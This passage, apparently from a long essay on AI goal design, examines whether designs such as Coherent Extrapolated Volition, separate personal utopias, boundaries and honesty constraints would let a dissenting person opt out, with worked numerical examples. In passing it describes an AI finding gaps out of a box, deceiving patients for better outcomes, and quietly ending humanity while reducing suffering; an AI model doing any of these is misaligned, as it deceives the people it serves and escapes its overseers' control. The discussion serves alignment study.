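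The table gives this last point some support. If the worst outcome is only as bad as the best is good, a 1 per cent minority can extract just 2 per cent of the future. Cederborg expects the imbalance to be much larger, because a superintelligence told to hurt someone as much as possible would keep finding worse ways to do it. Argument can't settle how large the imbalance is, because that depends on what minds can experience and on how the AI puts different people's utilities on one scale.

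Cederborg also argues that excluding religious fanatics would not remove the advantage, because PCEV would still give the most extra influence to whoever in the remaining group was most determined to hurt others. Suppose Steve would like everyone else punished but would give this up for some distant galaxies. He would get more galaxies if the punishment he had in mind were crueller.

Extrapolation also may not make people kinder. Todd and Jeff are animal rights activists who say the same things in public. Todd opposes suffering of every kind. Jeff thinks everyone would agree with him if they knew about factory farms, so he is patient with them. If he learned that most people would still eat meat after years of informed reflection, he would want them punished. Extrapolation gives him this information. It could turn him from a tolerant campaigner into a fanatic, and one Jeff could then have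 more bargaining power than many Todds.

### Improvements for everyone

Without the lottery, the delegates still need to know what happens if they fail to agree. The designers could make the AI do nothing in that case, and allow it to choose only options that everyone prefers to it doing nothing. Dave would be safe, because he could reject any plan that included changing him.

Cederborg argues that among billions of people there would be no such options. In his example, the fanatics believe that an AI which lets heretics go unpunished is unethical, and they would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. The heretics would rather have no AI than one that punishes them. Every option either punishes the heretics or does not, so somebody always objects. One fanatic and one heretic are enough to prevent the AI from curing a disease, even if the cure would benefit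 them both.

The designers could require an improvement for only 99.9 per cent of people, so that a few fanatics could not block everything. But Dave is one person in eight billion, so he would lose his veto too. They could instead count only how each option affects a person's own life. The fanatic's objection to the cure would then no longer matter, but Dave's objection to being changed still would. The AI would be ignoring some of what the group's members want, which Cederborg thinks it should do.

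### How much the definition settles

Dave's case relies on the idea that a group can want something even if one member refuses. People usually talk this way, but not always. If a jury must be unanimous, we wouldn't say it wants to convict when only eleven of its twelve jurors do. If humanity counted as wanting only what every human accepted, a Group AI would leave Dave alone, but it could do almost nothing else, because the fanatic's objection would apply again.

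People also say that a club does what its members want when its rules leave some matters to each member. A chess club can vote on its opening hours without voting on what its members eat for breakfast. Under Cederborg's stricter definition, an AI that protected Dave whatever everyone else wanted would no longer be a Group AI, even if the group decided everything else. So it is almost true by definition that a Group AI can't guarantee Dave's protection. A supporter of CEV could add the guarantee and still call the result CEV, and would then disagree with Cederborg only about the name.

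They would still disagree about something more important if the supporter wanted humanity to decide whether Dave gets his guarantee. Rovner asked Yudkowsky in 2004 to protect each person's control over themselves, and Yudkowsky answered that the programmers would then be making humanity's decision for it. Cederborg replies that the programmers are making a decision either way. He says nothing forces them to build an AI that takes wishes about Steve from billions of other people and gives Steve no control over those wishes, so if they build one, they have chosen to expose Steve to the risk.

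### If other people value Dave's autonomy

Most real people would not care about Dave's knuckles, and many would say they are his own business. If enough people felt that way, a Group AI would leave him alone because the group wanted it to. So a Group AI can leave one member alone, and in ordinary matters it often might.

Dave's protection would be weakest where other people felt most strongly. Suppose a simple majority decides, and 60 per cent think Dave should be free to crack his knuckles, so the AI lets him. If he also refuses a treatment for ageing, some of the same people may decide that he is throwing his life away. Support for leaving him alone could then fall to 45 per cent, and the AI would treat him. The people who changed sides might sincerely value autonomy but care more about keeping him alive.

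Cederborg goes further and says that a person who can't influence which preferences about them the AI adopts has no particular reason to expect it to help rather than hurt them. That claim is too strong. A small child has almost no control over what her parents want for her, but she can usually expect them to want good things. Steve could likewise conclude from how people treat each other that most of them wish him no harm.

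But he could believe this and still oppose the AI. If he thought there was a 1 per cent chance that it would adopt a wish to hurt him, and that this would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, he would get the same expected value, −0.01, as the people facing Yudkowsky's trolls. Cederborg says that, for essentially any human being, an AI needs SPADI to be better in expectation than extinction. To show this for every Group AI, he would need to show that each has a high enough chance of such an outcome. He identifies a clear mechanism for this in PCEV. For a CEV with different rules, he relies on the general point that people can overlook a fatal flaw, as they did with PCEV for years.

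### Leaving Dave's own affairs to Dave

One could keep the parliament but stop it from using certain preferences. Cederborg calls this modified PCEV (MPCEV). The AI ignores a preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule protects everyone else. The fanatics' wish to punish the heretics fails both tests, so their delegates can't use it to threaten anyone.

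Whether this rule protects Dave depends on why people want him changed. If they find the noise disgusting, the AI ignores their wish. If they are worried about his joints, their wish counts as concern for his well-being, so the AI weighs eight billion such wishes against his one and could change him. The AI would also count the wishes of the nine people who want to free a woman from her religion because they love her.

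Without the exception for concern, people could influence how the AI treated Dave only with his approval. The AI would then have to ignore what parents want for a newborn baby, who can't approve of anything. A better version might count concern only for people who cannot answer for themselves, and require approval from everyone else. It would also have to specify whether the actual Dave or an idealised Dave must approve. Cederborg's rule depends on what Steve would approve of, and if the AI uses an idealised Steve's approval, the actual Steve could still be overruled.

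The rule can also fail when nobody's preference is about Dave. Suppose eight colleagues share his office and want it to be quiet. They don't care how Dave feels about cracking his knuckles and would be just as happy with thicker walls. MPCEV counts all their preferences because they are only about what the colleagues themselves hear. If changing Dave's tastes is easier than building walls, the AI may change them, although no one asked it to. To prevent this, the designers have to limit what the AI may do to Dave as well as which preferences it counts. Proposals to draw a boundary around each person are meant to do this.

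The rule also leaves a gap for future minds. It covers the people the AI gets its goals from, which would not include minds created later. In one of the punishments Cederborg imagines, the AI creates new minds for a heretic to love and then torments them. The rule protects these minds only if the AI recognises that tormenting them is a way of hurting the heretic. A sadist who wanted to torment new minds that nobody else cared about would not break the rule. This is one reason to take seriously Cederborg's warning that SPADI is not sufficient.

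Even with these gaps, such a hybrid would protect Dave in the original case, provided that concern for his joints did not count. The group could still decide everything that was not about him. It would sometimes have to accept results that everyone disliked, as Sen's theorem shows, but that danger is much smaller than those in PCEV. Cederborg thinks such designs are a promising place to look for a better goal. The hybrid answers his objection by dropping the idea that the AI should do whatever the group wants.

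Another commenter proposed two other protections. Under the first, people could ask the AI to delete all knowledge of them from other people's minds, so that nobody could have wishes about them. Under the second, nobody could be kept in an outcome against their will, even if the only way out was suicide. Cederborg agreed that these rules would prevent some bad outcomes, but not the one in his example, because the fanatics want all heretics punished on principle, whether or not they remember any particular one. Someone like Dave, who wants to go on living among people who know him, would also have to give up a great deal to use these protections.

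### Safety measures and the choice of a goal

A supporter of CEV could reply that the designers don't have to get the goal right on the first attempt. A Last Judge could stop a bad outcome, or people could correct the AI as it runs. Cederborg thinks such measures could save everyone from something worse than extinction, but he denies that they help decide which goal to aim for.

He illustrates this with an AI that has the kind-sounding goal of reducing suffering. The most reliable way to end suffering is to leave nobody alive to suffer. A judge might stop the AI in time, and the designers might try again with a better definition of suffering, but the next version would reach the same conclusion because the problem is the goal, not its wording. Now suppose a second team wants to build an AI that maximises suffering, with identical safety measures. Anyone who had to fund one of the two would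 still care very much which it was. Since the designers can attach the same off switch to either AI, the switch doesn't help them choose between the goals.

Making the AI gentle does not solve the problem either. Cederborg imagines a suffering-reducing AI that avoids force, deception and sudden change. It offers people honest guidance that makes their lives more fulfilling, and nearly all of those who accept it decide that one child is enough. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a generation of eight billion would shrink to nobody after about 33 more, without anyone having done anything alarming.

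Others would postpone the question by building a different kind of AI first. Arbital recommends starting with an AI that carries out a limited task and attempting CEV only later. In the comments on the 2025 post, one reader proposed another kind of AI. Cederborg replied that it was not an alternative to a Group AI, because building it would not stop somebody from building a Group AI afterwards and was a step on the usual path towards one.

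A delay can give people time to find a flaw, though it does not answer the question. Arbital described the parliamentary version of CEV in 2016, and Cederborg published his objection in 2023. If someone had been able to build that version in 2017, people might not have noticed the problem until it was too late. Cederborg warns that there may not be much time, and that it will help only if people spend it examining possible goals.

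For Dave, it also matters who controls the safety measures. A judge who sees a happy world in which one man no longer enjoys cracking his knuckles is unlikely to shut it down. An AI that people can correct will follow whoever has the authority to correct it, so if everyone else has that authority, they will correct the AI until it changes Dave.

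## Which designs would let a person stay out, and what would they cost others?

Dave would be safer under a design that gave him something other people could not vote on, such as a share of the world's resources, a place to move to, a boundary around his person, a rule that binds the AI whatever anyone wants, or an AI of his own. These designs suit different objectors, and all of them require other people to give something up.

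### A separate utopia for each person

An AI that never combines people's volitions can't use eight billion of them to overrule Dave. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests giving everyone a personal utopia instead. Each person would have an AI advocate that shapes its own part of the universe according to that person's extrapolated volition. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, including bans on unwanted torture and on using one utopia as a weapon against another.

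This is close to what Rovner asked for in 2004, and it would suit Dave and the Cai who refuses on principle. It does less for a person who refuses idealisation, such as the woman with the will. Her advocate would leave the house to her niece, so she would need an advocate that simply followed her instructions.

In the discussion below the proposal, Cederborg objected that some advocates would want to hurt people outside their own utopias. In his example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anybody, but he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia and believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate looks for a way to punish him without breaking any rules. It designs OldSteve, a mind that Steve might have become in other circumstances and that Steve regards as a version of himself. OldSteve thinks he has a duty to exist, so he enthusiastically consents to his own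 creation. Nobody tortures him, but he suffers horribly because of the way his mind works.

Roko replied that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as powerful as the advocates. But Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement, so making the enforcers stronger would not help. A better reply was the "cosmic block", which would let Steve keep all information about himself out of other utopias, except the results of a few fixed tests. If Bob's advocate had never heard of Steve, it could not set out to design OldSteve, though Roko conceded that it might create somebody similar. To protect Steve, the block would also delete Bob's memories of him.

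OldSteve's suffering harms OldSteve, whether or not it also harms Steve. Separating people shifts some of the danger to the minds they create. Roko expects most people with enough resources to want a utopia full of other people, with themselves at the top. He gives the example of a man in a volcano lair whose companions exist only to keep him company. They consent, though a different world would suit them better. Roko hesitates to ban such companions, because that would deny them lives they would have enjoyed. He suggests relying on informed consent and perhaps a test of how much of a life is miserable. But consent is weak evidence when the man's own advocate designed the people giving it.

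Some people would rather destroy the whole arrangement than tolerate what goes on in someone else's utopia. Roko proposed letting anyone block a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses. Both amounts would then go to waste, which would give both sides a reason to negotiate.

Cederborg pointed out that people with modest needs could use this to kill. Suppose nineteen people have one unit of resources each. Ten of them could use nine units to block everything that keeps the other nine alive, and still have a tenth of a unit each, which might be all they want. A majority of 55 per cent with equal shares could cancel out everyone else's 45 per cent and keep 10 per cent for itself. An objector would be safe only as long as no such group minded how she lived.

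### Somewhere else to live

Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a "framework for utopia", in which people form communities with whatever rules they like and anyone may leave. A community can be strict because its members have chosen it. Similarly, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), would tolerate communities that treat their members harshly, provided that the members may leave. He holds that people are free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by going. Critics such as Susan Moller Okin replied that the people with most reason to leave, often women, may have the least money, schooling and independence to do so.

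A superintelligence could make leaving much easier for Dave by providing transport, a house and lessons in the local language. It could not provide the same friends, so he would still have to choose between staying with them and continuing to crack his knuckles. If he left, the people who wanted to change him would lose only his company.

Russell Wallace proposed a similar escape clause, which would have let people reject the path others were following. Wilson thought it sounded like "domain protection", an idea the two had been discussing on the SL4 list, with everyone starting in the CEV domain. Wallace objected to the collective part of CEV, but not to an AI that interpreted people's wishes intelligently, which he thought necessary to avoid the murderous genie. Wilson classed domain protection among plans that set rules for the rest of human history. He thought such plans were generally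 a bad idea, but did not rule out domain protection as part of a hybrid.

Because everyone would start inside the CEV domain, the AI might already have modelled Cai by the time he could leave. People who never understood the choice would also stay in by default, whereas they would stay out if everyone started outside.

### A boundary that moves with the person

Dave could stay at home if the protection went wherever he did. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argues that the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory lack a concept of boundaries. A boundary here is anything that roughly separates causes and effects on one side from those on the other, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Boundaries could also provide a baseline for bargaining, with each party keeping what is on their own side if the talks fail.

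Such a boundary would protect Dave without anyone having to weigh his wishes against other people's. It would even protect him from colleagues who only want a quiet office, because an AI that may not alter his mind would have to reduce the noise some other way, such as by building thicker walls.

Boundaries work less well against an AI that wants to hurt someone. Suppose an AI is forbidden to read Steve's mind or affect anything he does or experiences. It could still create people he would care about, hurt them, and make sure he never found out. Extending the boundary to everything he cares about would make different people's boundaries overlap, since Steve and his neighbour may both care about how the AI treats the same ancient monument. Cederborg compares this to keeping a clever AI in a box it wants to leave. Even if the designers close every gap that humans can find, the AI may find another.

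His remedy is SPADI, which everyone can have at once without contradiction. But SPADI does not protect the monument, and it would not have saved Dave from his colleagues, so Dave would also need a boundary.

A boundary requires other people to give up whatever would cross it. A perfectly strict one would stop anyone from lighting a fire upwind of Dave, so the designers have to decide how much smoke is too much, which requires a standard of harm.

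### Constraints that no wish can override

The designers could also constrain the AI directly. *Position* proposes a "floor" of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence, which includes solving the user's actual problem, is the AI's objective. The other three limit how it may pursue that objective, and it may not be even slightly dishonest to get a much better result. If no helpful action satisfies all three, it declines the request. Within these limits, the paper would let an AI adapt to people's different values, such as how much weight they put on family or independence.

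The paper applies this to CEV. If an AI following CEV concluded that idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, it would deceive people. An AI with the floor would not, because even extrapolated wishes could not override its constraints.

This would help Ines when she is deciding whether to refuse a treatment. According to the paper, an AI that cares only about outcomes is likely to discover that inflating patients' confidence makes them more likely to keep taking their medicine. Under the honesty constraint, the AI may not inflate Ines's confidence, but it may still choose what to emphasise and when to tell her things, as an honest doctor might.

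But once Ines has refused, the floor doesn't require the AI to accept her refusal. The AI could tell her the whole truth and still apply a rule she rejects, as long as the law permits it. The paper defines lawfulness as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, so lawfulness protects her from being singled out but not from a rule that applies to everyone.

The designers could bar the AI from applying its rules to anyone who refuses. The paper's fallback, declining to act, would then work less well. When a chatbot declines to write a letter, the user can write it herself. But if an AI runs the flood defences and every way of running them affects someone who has refused, declining may drown people. A constraint strict enough to protect every refuser from every effect could let any one of them overrule everyone else.

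### An AI that follows instructions

A person who distrusts every form of extrapolation may prefer an AI that does what she tells it. Such an AI would respect the woman with the will, but it would also hand Fred the empty box. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it is unclear what it means to match one person's preferences when those preferences change or conflict in different settings. They propose that a general assistant follow the standards of a good assistant instead. "Leave me out" is a fairly clear instruction, so an objector would mainly want those standards to include accepting a refusal.

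Cai's AI can keep him out of Ada and Ben's rule only if their AIs allow it, and Ada and Ben have told their AIs to bring him in. Without common rules, the side with better AIs wins, and Cai might have done better in a vote.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that obedience to a user's intentions is a good model for how people and AIs can live together. They also reject the view, for which they cite Yudkowsky's essay, that disagreements are misunderstandings which everyone's better self would resolve. In their account, societies work despite disagreements that argument cannot resolve, because people have ways of settling conflicts. They suspect that aiming for alignment might lead one group to impose its values on others.

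This starting point suits Cai better, since nobody has to show that he would agree in the end. But the standards Leibo and colleagues have in mind depend partly on social approval and disapproval. They acknowledge that these can also stabilise bad behaviour, and people like Cai tend to attract disapproval.

The designs protect different objectors:

| Design | Dave, whom others want to change | The woman who refuses idealisation | The Cai who refuses modelling |
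|---|---|---|---|
| Separate utopias | Yes, under the baseline rules | Only if her advocate takes instructions | No |
| Right to leave | If he moves away | If her new community does not idealise her | Only if he starts outside |
| Personal boundary | Yes, if it covers his mind | If it bars acting on an improved version of her | If it covers information about him |
| Honesty and lawfulness | Only if the law protects him | Only if the law protects her | Only if the law protects him |
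| Instruction-following AI | If others' AIs cannot overpower his | Yes, from her own AI | From his own AI, apart from basic understanding |

### What does the person get instead?

Whichever design people choose, they have to choose a baseline. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cai own land that would yield 45, 25 and 5 tonnes of grain a year if each worked alone. They actually trade and work for one another, which raises their incomes to 60, 30 and 15 tonnes. An AI then offers to run the land jointly. Land in the scheme yields 60 per cent more than it would if its owner worked alone, so if all three join, the total is 1.6 × 75 = 120 tonnes. The scheme gives Ada 55 tonnes, Ben 45 and Cai 20.

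The baseline for a person who leaves could be:

- the world as it was, so that the others make up any shortfall from the person's old income;
- an equal share, meaning a third of the land to work alone;
- protection from harm, so that nobody may take or damage the person's land, but nobody has to go on trading with them either.

| | Ada | Ben | Cai | Who gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the scheme | 55 | 45 | 20 | |
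| Leaves with the world as it was | 60 | 30 | 15 | Ada |
| Leaves with an equal share | 25 | 25 | 25 | Cai |
| Leaves with protection from harm | 45 | 25 | 5 | Nobody |

If Ada leaves and keeps her old income, her land provides 45 tonnes and Ben and Cai must supply the other 15. Their land yields 48 in the scheme, so they have 33 left between them. Ada gains 5, while they lose 32 and end up poorer than before the AI arrived, when they had 45.

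If Cai leaves with an equal share, Ada first has to give him land that would yield 20 tonnes. The land she and Ben keep yields 80 tonnes in the scheme, and the two of them used to receive 100, so they lose 20 while Cai gains 5. Ada, too, may have wanted to be left alone, but she loses almost half her farm so that Cai can be exempt.

Protection from harm burdens the others least, but a person who refuses loses a lot. Cai's income falls from 15 to 5 because Ada and Ben no longer need his work, though nobody has touched his land. If he refuses the scheme on principle, he has to live on a third of what he had before.

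The result also depends on whether a person who leaves may use the AI's farming methods. If so, Ada could get 72 from her own land, and an equal share would be worth 40 to anyone. Cai would then double his income by leaving, while Ben would still do slightly better in the scheme. This comes closest to separate utopias, where everybody has resources and an AI advocate. Roko thinks most human conflict could become a much easier negotiation over how to divide resources. That negotiation may be easier than one about religion, but Ada and Cai would still favour different baselines.

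### Effects that cannot be confined

If an AI cools the climate by a degree, it does so for Cai too. Exempting him from the effect would mean stopping it for everyone, so at most he can be excused from taking part and compensated if he suffers. Wilson asked the list to think about which matters in a society should depend on a non-unanimous consensus, and how to reach one with the least harm. The climate is an obvious candidate because everyone shares it, unlike Cai's view of his own death.

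Someone who has left could also endanger others by building a weapon or a dangerous AI on her own territory, so they will want to inspect it. Roko imagines a police force that can read everyone's mind to prevent attacks between utopias. Under that design, anyone who refuses to be modelled could not have a separate utopia. Inspectors could instead monitor energy use and shipments, but they would miss more threats, which would leave other people at greater risk.

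The harm an exemption does to others may depend on how many people already have one. Suppose a disease dies out once 90 per cent of people are immune, and a town of 1,000 can reach that level by vaccination. Up to 100 people can refuse the vaccine without endangering anyone. A 101st refusal puts others at risk, even though that person is asking for the same exemption as the first 100. The town could allocate the 100 exemptions by lottery or give them to the people who object most deeply, but measuring how deeply people object would require examining their minds closely.

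### Refusing in order to be paid

People may refuse because they hope others will compensate them for agreeing. If Ada can leave with her old income, Ben and Cai lose 32 tonnes when she does, so they would be better off giving her anything less than that to stay. She needs only 5 more tonnes to match what she would get by leaving, but she could ask for 30.

Protection from harm reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it. Ada would lose 10 by leaving, so her threat to leave would be a bluff. But Ben and Cai would still lose 17 if she left, and they can't easily tell whether she means it. An AI could find out by modelling her, but that would be a harsh way to treat a sincere objector.

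The designers could forbid payments for staying. Ada would still leave if her old income were the baseline, because she gains 5 without any payment. The ban would also block useful agreements, such as Ada and Ben's promise to compensate a nervous Cai if their rule harmed him. Among eight billion people, though, one departure usually does almost no harm to the rest. Hold-outs have bargaining power where a project needs everybody or a particular person, such as the owner of the last house in a valley due to become a reservoir. An exemption that lets the project continue without her gives her much less bargaining power than a veto does.

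### Changing one's mind

An objector also has to worry that someone will cancel her exemption. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligent AI. His worry applies to private territories too. A woman who relies on a superintelligence to respect her border is like a lodger whose landlord has a key but has never used it. Even if the landlord is kind, her privacy depends on his staying kind.

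The designers could try to make the exemption permanent. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), artificial general intelligence would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values, and run institutions that pursue them, for at least millions of years. A promise to an objector could therefore last as long as she needed it, but any errors in its drafting could last just as long. This is the worry behind Yudkowsky's one-way argument.

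A free right to return can discourage people from joining at the start. Suppose each person pays 10 to start a scheme that has an even chance of paying each member 30. Anyone who joins at the start expects 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. Someone who waits and joins for free only if the scheme succeeds expects 0.5 × 30 = 15. If everybody waits, nobody starts the scheme. A fee of 20 for joining late would reduce the value of waiting to 5, since people would pay it only after a success. But someone who stayed out because she misunderstood the scheme, and later realized her mistake, would also have to pay the fee.

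### An objector's children

A couple's refusal on their own behalf does not cover their daughter. Courts often let adults decline a blood transfusion for religious reasons but order one for a child who would otherwise die. An AI could likewise protect the girl from serious harm and let her choose for herself when she grows up. A treatment that works at any age can wait until then, but if it works only before the age of five, somebody has to decide for her, and either decision may be permanent.

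She also has to know that she has a choice. Nozick thought that children in his framework should somehow learn about the alternatives elsewhere, although their communities might want to keep that knowledge from them. Letting children learn this would be a real loss for a devout village whose members left to raise them away from outside influence. But if the children never learned about the alternatives, the right to leave would mainly benefit the generation that had already left. An AI that could preserve a founder's values for a million years could raise every later generation to be content with them.

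Children also complicate the division of resources. If the AI hands out shares only once, a couple with two shares and four children can leave each child half a share. If all families in their community are the same size, each grandchild gets a quarter. The AI could give every newborn a new share instead. But if 1 per cent of the population doubled in each generation and everyone else's numbers stayed constant, that group would hold more than half of all the shares after seven generations. People who could create new minds at will could reach a majority within hours.

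### If nearly everyone leaves

Some projects can survive a few exemptions but not many. Suppose a flood barrier costs 1,000 and protects 100 villagers, who each value it at 15. If they all contribute equally, each pays 10. If 33 opt out, the remaining 67 pay about 14.93 each, which is still worth it to them. If one more leaves, each share rises to about 15.15, and the others would rather do without. The barrier then isn't built, although it was worth 1,500 to the villagers and would have cost only 1,000.

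The villagers could avoid this by charging everyone whom the barrier protects. Someone who objects to a superintelligence improving her mind may not object to paying for flood protection, so her exemption could cover her mind and body but not her share of the bill. But a villager who objected to the barrier would still have to pay for it.

Mass departures would also change who decides matters that people still share. If 90 per cent of humanity opted out and their volitions no longer counted, the remaining 10 per cent would set the climate for everybody. People who leave therefore need to keep their say on whatever continues to affect them, which is possible only if they are willing to have their views counted. The Cai who refuses modelling would need to vote by ordinary ballot instead.

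If 90 per cent of people asked to leave, that might itself be a reason to stop. CEV would not necessarily shut down, though, because those people's extrapolated volitions might approve of it, and the AI would then carry on despite their refusals. The AI would detect this conflict if its designers had told it to count actual refusals.

Under Roko's proposal, everyone lives separately from the start, so there is no collective scheme that could lose its members. Roko suggests that people could negotiate the baseline rules, with AI assistance, when the system is set up. Those rules would apply to everyone, so a person who rejected them would still be bound by them in her own utopia.
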